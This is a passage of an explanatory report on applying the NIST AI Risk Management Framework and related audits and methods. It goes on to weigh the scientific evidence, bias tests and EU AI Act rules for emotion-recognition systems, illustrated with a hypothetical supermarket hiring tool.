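Nearly all of these practices are also in the AI RMF, but an agency can't drop monitoring because it has a high tolerance for risk. The agency still decides whether a system counts as high-impact, much as employers in New York decide whether the bias audit law covers their software. Its own chief AI officer can also waive a practice in writing. Self-approval is therefore still possible, but it leaves a record that others can question.

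The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has checked whether agencies meet the basic requirement of knowing what AI they have. In December 2023 it reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it reviewed had listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI. Five of the 20 inventories were comprehensive. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as a missing entry for a system's stage of development.

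This audit is better evidence than a survey because auditors checked the agencies' records against the rules instead of asking agencies how well they were doing. It predates OMB's minimum practices, so it can't show whether those work. Even a complete inventory is only a list, but that is what NIST asks for in Govern 1.6, one of the easiest subcategories to meet. Three quarters of the agencies that had an inventory had still got part of it wrong.

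### Scoring an organisation against the AI RMF

Survey respondents who place their company at "level 2" may each mean something different by it. Dotan and colleagues tried to make such judgements explicit by building a maturity model based directly on the AI RMF. A maturity model is a scheme for rating how well developed an organisation's practices are. They noticed that existing models, many of them from technology and consulting companies, each used their own categories and assumed a single route to improvement. In Microsoft's model, for example, support from senior managers comes at the last stage, whereas in a small company it often starts with the founder.

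About 60 statements, grouped under nine topics, are based on the framework's subcategories. For example, the statement for Measure 2.11 is that the company regularly evaluates and documents bias and fairness issues in a given system. Every statement describes an action that somebody could verify, which excludes claims like "our AI is fair". Evaluators can score each statement or only the nine topics, and they skip any that don't yet apply, such as monitoring for a system still in development.

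The evaluator rates each statement low, medium or high on three measures:

- Coverage is how much of what NIST asks for the company does.
- Robustness is whether the work is regular, systematic and adaptable, with enough resources, trained people and the involvement of the whole business.
- Input diversity is how many kinds of people, inside and outside the company, contribute.

A low rating counts as one point, medium as two and high as three. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give a score of 2; 6 or 7 give a score of 3; 8 give a score of 4; and 9 give a score of 5. The evaluator must also record the evidence for each rating.

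Dotan and colleagues scored two companies on how they measure risk, using one published document from each. OpenAI's was an April 2023 statement of about 1,200 words on its approach to safety, and Duolingo's was an 18-page set of standards for its English test. The last column below adds an invented case in which the supermarket chain tests its hiring tool four times a year for every risk NIST lists, under a well-funded company policy, but consults nobody outside the company.

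| | OpenAI | Duolingo | Supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Low (1) | High (3) | High (3) |
| Robustness | Low (1) | Medium (2) | High (3) |
| Input diversity | Low (1) | Low (1) | Low (1) |
| Points | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Score | 1 | 3 | 3 |

OpenAI's document covered only two of the risks NIST lists, performance and privacy, and described in one sentence how the company had improved accuracy. Duolingo's document covered all of the risks except environmental impact and third-party issues such as copyright, but it contained little evidence that test takers or universities had input.

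The choice of document greatly affected the score. In December 2023 OpenAI published a 27-page plan for catastrophic risks, which Dotan and colleagues describe as very detailed but left out of the score. A score based on public documents measures what a company publishes, so a company with poor practices but well-written documents would score well.

The supermarket chain would also get a 3 whatever its tests found. It could find every quarter that older applicants were shortlisted at a third of the rate of younger ones and still keep its score. Dotan and colleagues deliberately left results out of the scoring, because NIST does the same and because they think organisations should be free to interpret fairness for themselves. They acknowledge that this leaves room for "ethics washing", in which a company looks responsible without being so. They partly address this by averaging the scores for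 each function. A company that scores high on Govern and low on the rest may have written policies that it doesn't carry out.

At least one of the framework's flaws carries over to the model. The questionnaire statement that matches Manage 1.4 also omits the people a system makes decisions about, so the chain can get full marks on it without writing anything about applicants.

It is also unclear how closely two evaluators' scores would agree. Dotan and colleagues regard subjective judgement as a strength, since the aim is to give reasons rather than an objective number, but they expect scores to vary widely. The paper adds to the uncertainty by using a scale of 1 to 5 in the main text and 1 to 4 in the appendix. For now, the model is more useful to a company that wants to find its own gaps than to an investor who wants to compare two companies.

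### A face recognition company seen from outside

A single case report can show that a risk exists or that an instruction in a framework is hard to apply, but not how common the problem is or what would have happened without the framework.

*Application of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to Surveillance Technology* (Swaminathan and Danks, 2024) applies the AI RMF to Clearview AI, whose software lets police match a photograph against a database of faces. The company collected the images, possibly more than 40 billion, from the internet without people's consent. The analysis is based on patents and public documents rather than inside access to the company.

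They found Map slow and complicated, so they condensed part of it into a six-row table covering the system's use, potential impact, data, complexity, legal requirements and autonomy. For Clearview, the entries include a significant social impact, highly sensitive data and undisclosed algorithms. The main advantage of a table like this is that it is quick to fill in, but it needs clearer definitions. For example, the entry for autonomy is "high", followed by a note that a person has to interpret the results, which would normally make autonomy lower.

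The analysis identified four main risks. Clearview's database invades the privacy of people who never agreed to be in it. The software may misidentify women and people of colour more often, probably because of its training data. Thieves could steal the data, and clients could use the system to harass someone. The framework put these problems in order and attached a remedy to each, such as independent tests of accuracy, encryption, and a certified operator at every client. Journalists, regulators and researchers had already raised all four risks, and Clearview had suffered a data breach in February 2020, so the case doesn't support Swaminathan and Danks's argument that the framework can reveal risks that might otherwise go unnoticed.

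Swaminathan and Danks also concluded that Clearview need not shut down, and contrasted this with the EU AI Act, which bans building face recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet. A voluntary framework can therefore lead to recommended improvements for a product that a law would prohibit. They recommend that the company obtain truly informed consent, which for billions of scraped photographs would effectively mean rebuilding the database from scratch. NIST's framework does allow for a decision not to proceed, but a company is unlikely to make that decision about its only product.

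The paper is more original on what the AI RMF lacks. NIST's safety guidance is of little use for military systems, such as the face recognition Ukraine has used to identify Russian soldiers, because in war physical harm can be a system's purpose. Swaminathan and Danks also want rules on combining data, because someone's location and shopping history reveal more when combined. They suggest limiting how long an organisation may keep combined data, with different limits for different purposes, such as criminal investigations and medical care.

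The last gap they identify concerns company structure. A subsidiary may collect personal data on one set of terms, and its parent may then use the data for something else. They propose that the original terms should bind whoever acquires the data. If the developer of the hiring tool were sold to an insurer, for example, the insurer could still use the applicants' CVs only for hiring.

### Sensors and factory machines

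*Materiality and Risk in the Age of Pervasive AI Sensors* (Stewart, Moss and colleagues, 2024) uses NIST's seven trustworthiness characteristics to compare five kinds of sensor, from simple thermometers to chips that run a machine learning model. One kind sends its data to an AI system in a distant data centre, and another does all the processing on the sensor.

| Characteristic | Processing in a data centre | Processing on the sensor |
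|---|---|---|
| Validity and reliability | Developers can test the model on standard datasets | A smaller model can represent less, and updating it is difficult |
| Security | Attackers can reach it over the network | Attackers have few ways in, but the chip has little room for protection |
| Privacy | Raw data often leave the device, and companies can pool them | Raw data stay on the device |
| Fairness | The model needs varied training data and extensive testing | Shrinking a model tends to worsen its biases, and testing it after release is hard |

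A company that chose the second kind to protect people's privacy could therefore make discrimination harder to find. This is an example of the conflicts that NIST says can arise between its characteristics. The researchers based the comparison on their reading of earlier work and their own judgement of relative risk, and did not test any sensors.

They also point out that bias can start in the hardware. Blood-oxygen sensors have to be calibrated for a patient's skin tone, and the image sensors in digital cameras affect how different skin tones appear in a picture. A team that checks only its model and dataset would miss these sources of bias.

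Stewart and colleagues think the AI RMF doesn't adequately capture several risks: the volume of data, surveillance, the power that designers gain over people's behaviour, and waste. NIST does mention privacy and environmental impact, so the omission is smaller than it sounds. The stronger point is that there are too many devices for anyone to give informed consent to each one they pass in a day. There were 14.3 billion connected devices in use in 2022, and even a coffee machine can contain a camera to recognise which pod someone has put in. Map, Measure and Manage deal with one system at a time, so every device could pass even if their combined effect became intolerable.

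*TAI-PRM* (Vyhmeister and Castane, 2024) adapts failure mode and effects analysis, a method well established in factories, to AI. A team lists the ways each part of a system could fail, along with the causes and consequences, then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, expected frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. *TAI-PRM* combines this method with the ISO 31000 cycle and sorts failures into 11 families, including bias, privacy, transparency, conflict with users' values, robustness and safety.

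They give the example of a system that fails to recognise people because its training data didn't include certain accessories. Suppose the system is a camera that should stop a robot arm when a worker comes near. A team might score this failure 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, for a product of 160. Needless stops caused by a dirty lens might score 3, 8 and 1, for a product of 24. Without the detection score, the products would be 20 and 24, and the team would clean the lens first.

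A detection score, which is higher for failures that are harder to notice, is a valuable addition for AI in general because the longest-lasting harms often go unnoticed. An ordinary risk matrix doesn't include one. The developer of the hiring tool could give "underrates older applicants" a 9 for detection and a server crash a 1.

But multiplying scores can rank a nuisance above a failure that could kill someone. A potentially fatal failure scored 10 for severity and 2 on each of the other two scales gets 40 points, while a nuisance scored 3, 5 and 3 gets 45. The scores are only ranks, and a severity of 10 isn't ten times as bad as a 1. A sensible team would deal with any failure above a certain severity, whatever its total.

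Vyhmeister and Castane, who developed the method, used it in a European project with several manufacturers and report that it identified failures relevant to trustworthy AI. That result doesn't show that it found more failures than the factories' existing analysis would have. A comparison between two teams at the same factory, one using each method, could settle this at fairly low cost.

Some organisations, including Workday, which sells personnel software, and the city of San José in California, have also written accounts of their own work with the AI RMF for NIST to publish. These accounts can show which department took charge or how a company matched its existing paperwork to the subcategories. However, they are written by volunteers describing their own employers, and an organisation that had tried the framework and given up would have little reason to send NIST an account.

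### What practitioners know about risk

For *AI and the iterable epistopics of risk* (2024), Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart held about five hours of open-ended conversation with five people: three from a medical device manufacturer, a security expert who worked on vehicles, and a policy expert from the UK's medical device regulator. Many others they approached refused to speak on the record, and the manufacturer insisted on approving what the researchers published.

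The security expert described a car's braking system with 18 to 23 sensors, each of which used machine learning. He and his colleagues interviewed the safety engineers who had to sign off the system and would have been answerable in court for an accident. The engineers told them, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle." This is one expert's recollection of what other people said, so it can't show how many engineers are in the same position. It does show that a company can fail to apply a framework such as the AI RMF because it doesn't know a system contains AI, which the supplier may not have disclosed. The supermarket chain, for example, might assess its hiring tool carefully but never assess its shift-planning software because it doesn't know that the software uses AI.

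The manufacturer's data scientist described a different difficulty. Regulators often judge a new device by comparing it with a similar one already on the market, but a new AI device may have no predecessor. The manufacturer then has to work out for itself what accuracy is acceptable, he said, and the regulator may judge whether it did so fairly. NIST leaves organisations to set their own risk tolerance, treating it mainly as a matter of how much risk they are willing to accept. He also saw it as a technical problem with no agreed method.

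The regulator found the existing rules vague about automation. They distinguished only between devices that inform treatment and devices that drive it. That doesn't settle how to classify a device that recommends a treatment and waits for a doctor to start it, which differs from one that goes ahead unless the doctor stops it. The hiring tool has the same ambiguity. A company could describe the process as human oversight whether recruiters must open a CV before rejecting it or may reinstate a rejected applicant if they happen to look.

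Crabtree and colleagues grouped the risks they heard about by where they arise: in developing something new, inside the machine, among its users, and in regulation itself. A general checklist could easily miss some of these. Engineers may verify software separately from the hardware it runs on, and so never test the two together. Customers may ask for more automation and accept more errors in return.

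Crabtree and colleagues defend their small sample by arguing that insight matters more than numbers in this kind of research. That is fair for discovering risks, and a larger survey with fixed questions would probably not have uncovered the brakes. But the small sample gives no basis for deciding which of the risks deserves the most money.

One of them follows from the way companies update software. A manufacturer may make many small changes to a product, none of which seems important enough for a new assessment, until the product differs substantially from the one the regulator approved. The developer of the hiring tool could do the same with monthly updates that each lower older applicants' scores by an amount too small to notice. Comparing every new version with the one that passed the original test, as well as with last month's, would reveal the cumulative drop.

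## How accurately affect recognition systems read emotions

An update to the hiring tool could also add a new feature, such as a recorded video interview that scores how enthusiastic each applicant seemed. The tool would then perform affect recognition, which means inferring emotions or moods from faces, voices, bodies or text. Laws usually call this emotion recognition, and the EU bans most uses of it in workplaces. Affect recognition is difficult for any risk framework to handle because so much depends on construct validity. The developer would have to show that the score measures enthusiasm and not, for example, a wide smile or good lighting.

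### From a face to a score

*Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2021) lists inputs that affect recognition systems can use: facial expressions, gait, gestures, skin conductance, blood flow, breathing, the force of a touch, speech and writing. To learn from these signals, a model needs examples with labels, which are treated as the correct answers. Developers can get labels by asking performers to act out a named emotion, asking annotators what they see in a recording, or asking the people in it how they felt.

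Some labels are categories, most often anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, plus "neutral". Others are positions on two scales, valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated the person is). Contentment and excitement are both pleasant, but excitement has higher arousal.

A model that uses categories gives each label a score, and developers usually scale the scores to add up to 100%. A result of "anger, 70%" therefore means only that anger scored higher than the other labels. An applicant who is concentrating will still get a score for anger, because "concentrating" isn't one of the labels.

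*Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud et al., 2026) describes a system for people wearing virtual reality headsets, which hide the upper face. Twenty volunteers wore a headset with seven sensors that recorded the electrical activity of facial muscles, while three cameras filmed the lower face. Each volunteer saw the name of an emotion for two seconds and then, for six seconds, a photograph of someone expressing it. The researchers asked them to feel the emotion and then show it. There were 35 photographs, five for each of six emotions and five neutral ones. The software divided the recordings into one-second windows, turned the images and the muscle signals into two lists of 128 numbers, joined the lists and calculated seven scores.

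The system reached a macro-F1 of 51% on two volunteers whose recordings it hadn't trained on, compared with 41% for the cameras alone and 43% for the muscle sensors alone. A label's F1 is high only if its precision and true positive rate are both high, and macro-F1 is the average over all the labels. An existing program for analysing whole faces was right about 16% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven labels.

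The 51% figure rests on less evidence than the dataset's 35,649 samples suggest. The samples come from at most 700 performances, and testing on two other people could have given quite a different result. The labels also record which emotion each photograph showed, not whether the volunteer felt it.

### What "accurate" can mean

Suppose an applicant lowers her eyebrows while reading an interview question, and affect recognition software reports anger. A vendor who calls the software accurate could be making any of three claims.

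| Claim | Source of the correct answer | What it means for this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a movement | Trained coders or muscle sensors | Her eyebrows moved down |
| Matching observers | People who watch the recording | Most viewers would say she looks angry |
| Knowing the feeling | Her own report, or an event known to cause the feeling | She is angry |

*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that psychologists have often confused matching observers' judgments with knowing what the person in the picture felt. Two thirds of the face perception studies it surveyed from 2000 to 2020 used pictures from four sources, and most of those pictures were posed. Someone posing for a camera need not feel anything, so viewers' answers can be checked only against one another, not against a real feeling. Nierula's photographs came from one of those four sources.

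A system that matches human observers can also copy their mistakes. Dawel and colleagues compare this with judging trustworthiness from faces, which people do poorly, even though their impressions influence elections and criminal sentences. Software that reproduced those impressions perfectly would still be bad at identifying trustworthy people.

The evidence for affect recognition systems is strongest for detecting facial movements. Researchers describe these with the Facial Action Coding System, which gives each visible movement a number, such as 4 for lowered eyebrows and 12 for raised corners of the lips. Human coders need weeks of training and work slowly, so software that can do the job is useful. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reports that such software agreed with expert coders more than 90% of the time on posed, well-lit pictures taken from the front.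 It did worse on everyday pictures. In a 2017 contest, researchers trained 38 programs on a million images, and accuracy fell below 83% and F1 below 0.65. Accuracy can look better than F1 because most movements are absent from most pictures, so a program that always answers "absent" is usually right. Newer programs should do better, but even a perfect one would show only which facial movements a person made, not what emotion the person felt.

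How well people agree on the emotion a face shows depends heavily on how researchers ask. When people choose from a short list of emotions, they pick the expected one 72% to 93% of the time for faces from their own culture, depending on the emotion, and 58% to 88% of the time for faces from other cultures. But when people from several countries used their own words, they gave the expected emotion or a synonym only about 25% to 49% of the time. People also readily call a scowling face "determined" or "puzzled" if the list includes those words. A benchmark with six or seven possible answers therefore makes faces look less ambiguous than they are.

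### How often people make the expected face

Whether software can identify a feeling from a face depends on how closely feelings and facial expressions are linked. According to basic emotion theory, developed mainly by the psychologist Paul Ekman, a few emotions each have a universal facial expression. In a well-known study recounted in *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions*, members of a Papua New Guinea group without writing showed how they would look in situations such as the death of their child. Americans recognised the intended emotions with high accuracy. Later work has supported the theory less. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, a study in northern Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces.

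Those studies mostly concern the expressions people recognise or pose. Barrett and colleagues also looked at the expressions people make during real emotions, using an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected expression in 22% of emotional episodes, with rates from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 33 of 174 smiled in the way that supposedly signals real happiness. Whether fighters were interacting with the audience predicted this smile better than how happy they said they felt.

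In a revised analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found that the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, or 23% when they counted partial expressions. They concluded that the six classic emotions don't reliably occur with their predicted expressions.

Affect recognition software infers feelings from faces, so how often people make a face without feeling the emotion matters more than how often they make it when they do feel it. Most studies don't report the former. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett estimates that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry and notes that they also scowl when they aren't.

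Suppose 1,000 applicants record interviews and 40 of them are angry. A quarter of those 40, or 10 people, scowl. If 5% of the other 960 scowl because they are concentrating, that adds 48 people. Software that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would flag 58 applicants, only 10 of them angry, and miss the other 30 angry applicants. Better cameras wouldn't help, because the software already detects every scowl.

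### The case for expressions

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) draws a different conclusion from the same analysis. It points out that the association between emotions and facial signals is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the combined effects reported in earlier reviews across social and personality psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left out relevant studies, such as those that measured amusement, and that including them would have strengthened the association.

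Defenders of basic emotion theory also object to judging it only by facial expressions of six emotions. Barrett and colleagues reply that researchers have published about ten times as many experiments on those six as on the others, and that studies of other emotions have the same weaknesses.

The defenders' best evidence comes from a much larger experiment. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and compared them with what participants said they felt. These reports varied along 21 dimensions, and the facial reactions predicted at least 12 of them. Because the experiment used reactions to real material and participants' own reports, it is a more direct test than posed photographs of whether feelings can be read from faces. However, it also found very large individual differences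 in what people felt.

The two sides disagree more about what counts as a strong link than about the numbers. Durán and Fernández-Dols found an average correlation of 0.30 between how strongly people felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the expected face. If both follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of people, the one who shows more of the expected face also feels more of the emotion about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A correlation of that size is respectable in psychology, but it is a poor basis for rejecting a job applicant.

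An affect recognition system that often misreads individuals could still be useful for measuring averages. A film studio that compared 5,000 viewers' reactions to two trailers could learn which one amused people more, because many individual errors would cancel out, though errors that all run in the same direction would not. Mohammad similarly holds that machines can never infer someone's true emotional state but can infer some small aspects of emotion well enough to be useful.

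A further problem is that a model trained on people copying photographs may learn expressions that hardly anyone makes in an interview. In *Facial Expressions of Basic Emotions in Japanese Laypeople*, participants showed every target emotion clearly when they copied photographs, but only happiness and surprise when they acted out a scenario. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* found that when actors performed detailed scenarios, only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) had even moderately reliable and specific facial expressions.

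Context may improve accuracy more than additional pictures would. Barrett and colleagues think software might read emotions better if it followed one person across many situations and combined the face with voice, posture, bodily signals and what is happening at the time. The supermarket couldn't do this because it meets each applicant only once, for a few minutes.

### Tests for bias

The best-known test for racial bias is Lauren Rhue's 2018 study, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*. She ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players, even when she controlled for how much they smiled. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as players smiled more.

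Nobody had recorded what the players felt, so Rhue couldn't tell which ratings were correct. Her comparison is informative because it controls for smiling and so shows that similar expressions received different ratings. Her results describe two products as they were in 2018, and most developers can now use a general-purpose model that handles pictures and sound.

*Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that process text, images, audio and video, and compared their accuracy by age, gender, skin tone, language and country of origin. It did not test emotion recognition, but it covered closely related tasks, including estimating people's age, verifying identity, recognising activities and transcribing speech. The gaps between groups were generally smaller for images and video. Accuracy on audio was much lower, with large gaps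 between ages, genders and languages, and the models often repeated the same few answers. These results still give developers a reason to test voices separately from faces, because a model with small gaps on video may have large gaps on audio.

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how accurately the language model Llama 3.1 405B identified emotions in short written scenarios. The model answered from the viewpoint of people who varied in sex, race, disability, income, education and age (from 5 to 70), and it was less accurate when it took the viewpoint of under-represented groups. This is evidence about how the model simulates members of those groups. Real members might have answered differently from both the model and the answer scored as correct.

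Cultural differences can cause errors even when the software detects every facial movement correctly. In the experiment with 45,231 reactions, many facial movements differed in intensity between Japan and the Western countries although they accompanied similar feelings. An enthusiasm score with a cut-off based on American faces could therefore misjudge Japanese applicants. Annotators can introduce the same error, since people agree less about faces from other cultures.

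Autistic applicants face a similar risk. *Mismatching Expressions* compared the movement of many points on the faces of autistic and non-autistic people and found that whether an expression looks more or less intense can depend on the part of the face. A model trained to recognize enthusiasm on non-autistic faces might give an enthusiastic autistic applicant a lower score. This would be "screen out", which a comparison of large groups may not reveal.

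Testing for such bias requires better labels than most datasets have. If annotators see anger in Black faces more readily than in white ones, a model that copies them will look fair when tested against their labels, as the hiring tool did when tested against biased managers' ratings. The developer could instead record people from each group reacting naturally to the same material, ask them how they felt, and use their answers to compare the model's errors across groups. People may not know or admit what they feel, but their reports don't depend on a stranger's view of their face.

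### Claims that machines equal or beat people

Language models come close to people at predicting how other people will rate a picture. *Evaluating the capacity of large language models to interpret emotions in images* found that ratings from GPT-4, now an old model, correlated with human ratings at 0.87 for valence and 0.72 for arousal. This supports the claim that these systems can match observers' judgments. Psychologists could use such ratings to save the cost of having people rate their test pictures, but the ratings don't reveal what anyone in a picture feels.

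*Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* compared three models with human participants. One model did better than the participants in half of a test on bodily gestures.

| | Positive emotions | Negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 77% |
| Pro 2 | 85% | 59% |
| Flash 2 | 80% | 51% |
| Pro 1.5 | 64% | 53% |

If positive and negative emotions count equally, Pro 2 averages 72% and people 76%. Pro 2 outperformed people on positive emotions, but the same study attributes a positivity bias to the models. A model that leans towards positive answers will do well on positive gestures and badly on negative ones without reading either kind better. The test also compares answers with the emotion assigned to each gesture, so a high score isn't evidence that a model would correctly identify how an applicant felt.

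The most convincing evidence that software can outperform people comes from experiments on pain. *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment*, a review, describes experiments in which software had to tell real pain from faked pain. The researchers caused the real pain with cold, so they had good reason to treat those expressions as genuine. In one experiment, software was right 85% of the time and trained observers 55%. In another, with 26 participants, software was right 88% of the time and people 49%, about the same as guessing.

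These experiments give limited support to the claim that software can recognize what a person feels, because they show that a face can contain information that people miss and a machine can use. But the software only had to choose between two possibilities, and the laboratory produced clear examples of both. An interview provides no such examples. Most applicants have a reason to look keen, many are both nervous and interested, and the developer has no equivalent of the cold water to establish whose interest is genuine.

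In *The rise of super-emotional intelligence*, published in October, Bonnaire, Corona-Strauss and Strauss (2026) propose a design for "super-emotional intelligence", a system that would perceive, model, regulate and respond to emotions better than skilled human experts. They put today's systems at or below human level and acknowledge that no study has validated the complete design.

Bonnaire and colleagues describe a system that would use signals people can't normally perceive in one another, such as tiny movements of the muscles around the ears, and changes in sweat and heart rate measured by camera. They say that none of these signals measures emotion. Skin conductance, for instance, rises with both pleasant and unpleasant arousal, and also with effort, novelty and temperature. The ear signals are very small, and most of the published effects come from averaging laboratory recordings over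 many trials or several minutes. Any advantage over people would be in tracking valence, arousal and effort from moment to moment, not in naming emotions such as anger.

They also warn against reading too much into existing results. One system detected stress with 85% accuracy, but this was in a small pilot where the researchers had induced the stress. In another study, with 200 participants, a language model's replies seemed more empathetic when it received information about users' facial expressions. This doesn't show that the model read emotions accurately, because people can feel understood by a system that has misjudged them.

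Bonnaire and colleagues propose a stricter test of perception than any that current claims have passed. The system's estimate would have to correlate more closely with a person's own report than the best human expert's estimate does, and the test would use people, cultures and devices new to the system. The estimate would also have to correlate more closely with experts' ratings. This second requirement is odd, because a system more accurate than the experts must sometimes disagree with them. The comparison with self-reports is a better test of whether the system detects the feeling. Bonnaire and colleagues accept that their claim about perception is false if the extra signals don't predict what people say they feel better than the face and voice alone.

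## Adapting risk management to affect recognition

A company in the EU could not lawfully add an enthusiasm score to its hiring tool, because the AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work extends to recruitment. Companies elsewhere often have to decide for themselves whether to use such a score, and the AI RMF gives them little help with the difficulties specific to emotions. Under Map 2.3 they should check construct validity, but NIST doesn't explain that what a person feels, what they try to convey and what an onlooker perceives can differ. Researchers and a standards body have written more specific guidance.

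### Guidance written for emotions

*An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) calls the people whose emotions a system reads "Emoters". The developer is responsible to them for the system's design and validity, and the deployer, which Ong calls the Operator, is responsible for the data it collects and the decisions it makes. The system's benefit to the Emoter must outweigh its harm to them. This test is much stricter than NIST's risk tolerance because the money a company saves doesn't count as a benefit. Ong admits that the test is hard to apply in hiring, where applicants may feel that the employer will use their emotions against them, and he leaves open how to weigh the two sides.

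He is more definite about systems used on a new population. Suppose a developer trained its model on white adults in Europe and a customer wants to use it on elderly people in Singapore. The customer can't retrain the model, and the developer has no reason to pay for new tests. Ong makes the customer responsible, and wants it to demand proof during contract negotiations that the model is valid for its own population. This is good advice because a buyer has more influence before signing.

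Ong also wants deployers to choose one specific purpose in advance. In his example, a bank records customers' emotions "to better understand our customers" and uses the results to improve service. Later someone tries using the same data to predict creditworthiness, a use that nobody has validated and customers never agreed to.

In 2021, Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, mostly based at Microsoft, published a shorter checklist, *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*. They searched the web for commercial uses of emotion recognition and found them in market research, hiring, cars, security, education and mental health. They identified three kinds of harm: losing access to something important, such as a job; physical or psychological injury; and infringement of human rights. Their 12 guidelines fall under four headings.

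| Heading | What the organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Communication | Don't treat predictions as the truth about a feeling; describe outputs in specific terms; explain the system's purpose and limits |
| Consent | Get agreement before measuring anything; make sure people understand what happens to their data; let them refuse without losing an important opportunity |
| Calibration | Train on data that represent the people concerned; allow for individual and cultural differences; let users give feedback to improve the system |
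| Contingency | Let people delete their data; give them a way to report problems and say who is accountable; detect conditions unlike those in training |

One suggestion is to report the expression instead of the emotion. A car could report "closed eyes" rather than "drowsiness", and a photo library could label a picture "downturned mouth" rather than "sad person". These labels are closer to what the system detects, but a manager who received "downturned mouth" for an employee 40 times in a week would probably still conclude that the employee was unhappy.

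Hernandez and colleagues concede that some existing uses, such as selecting job candidates or looking for cheating in exams, can't easily satisfy the guideline on refusal. They suggest changing the use, for example to helping interviewers run better interviews. They also point out that many companies buy emotion recognition as a ready-made online service, so the people who understand its limits don't control how it is used.

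Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, argues that documents such as model cards come too late, and that their authors have an incentive to present their own work favourably. Mohammad's ethics sheet is for an earlier stage, before anyone has built a system. It contains 50 considerations grouped under task design, data, method, impact and evaluation, and privacy and social groups. Some would be easy to miss with a general framework, including whether automation would shift power, whether to measure groups instead of individuals, and what harm a system could do even when it works as designed.

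Published research supports Mohammad's case for thinking about uses early. Hupont, Tolan and colleagues (2022), in *The landscape of facial processing applications*, found 37,194 papers on analysing faces, of which only 211 both mentioned a specific application and reported an experiment or trial of it. A company that buys technology based on such research can't assume that anyone has considered its particular use. However, Mohammad deliberately leaves readers to decide whether to build a system, so a team could work through all 50 of his considerations and still approve a bad idea.

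The engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, in June 2024. It covers the development, deployment and decommissioning of systems that detect, simulate or respond to emotions, so it applies even to a chatbot that simulates empathy without detecting emotions.

Neither Ong nor Hernandez and colleagues tested their advice on a real product. The advice is useful because it makes specific mistakes easier to notice. Like NIST, they leave the final decision to the organisation, whereas the EU has made part of that decision in law.

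### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and educational institutions. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 44 Risks and limits of emotion-recognising AI systems* gives the reasons. Lawmakers had serious doubts about the science because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and even within one person. They also cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people can hardly refuse.

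The Commission published guidelines on the Act's bans on 4 February 2025. They aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The term "workplace" covers virtual workplaces and the whole employment relationship "from recruitment to dismissal", according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* quotes an example from the guidelines in which a supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its employees are happy. This example would apply directly to the supermarket chain.

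Another recital lists what counts as an emotion, including happiness, sadness, anger, shame and satisfaction. It excludes pain and fatigue, so an airline may use a system that detects tired pilots. It also excludes obvious expressions such as a frown, a smile or a raised voice, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) applies this to sales calls, where software may report that a salesperson is smiling but not that they are happy. This is close to the relabelling that Hernandez and colleagues suggested, except that the company must also not infer the emotion.

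The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace exempts medical and safety uses. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the Commission wants both exceptions read narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be approved medical devices, and an employer can't describe general monitoring for stress or burnout as medical. Safety means protecting life and health, not preventing theft or fraud. HRD reports that personal training is also allowed, provided that the results don't reach the people responsible for personnel decisions. An employee practising sales calls would have to trust the employer to keep the results from those people.

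The ban's scope is not fully settled. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system includes inferring intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. A system that predicts from video calls which employees are about to resign might therefore fall outside it, although the Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too. The Future of Privacy Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods, or software whose main purpose is something else, such as transcribing meetings.

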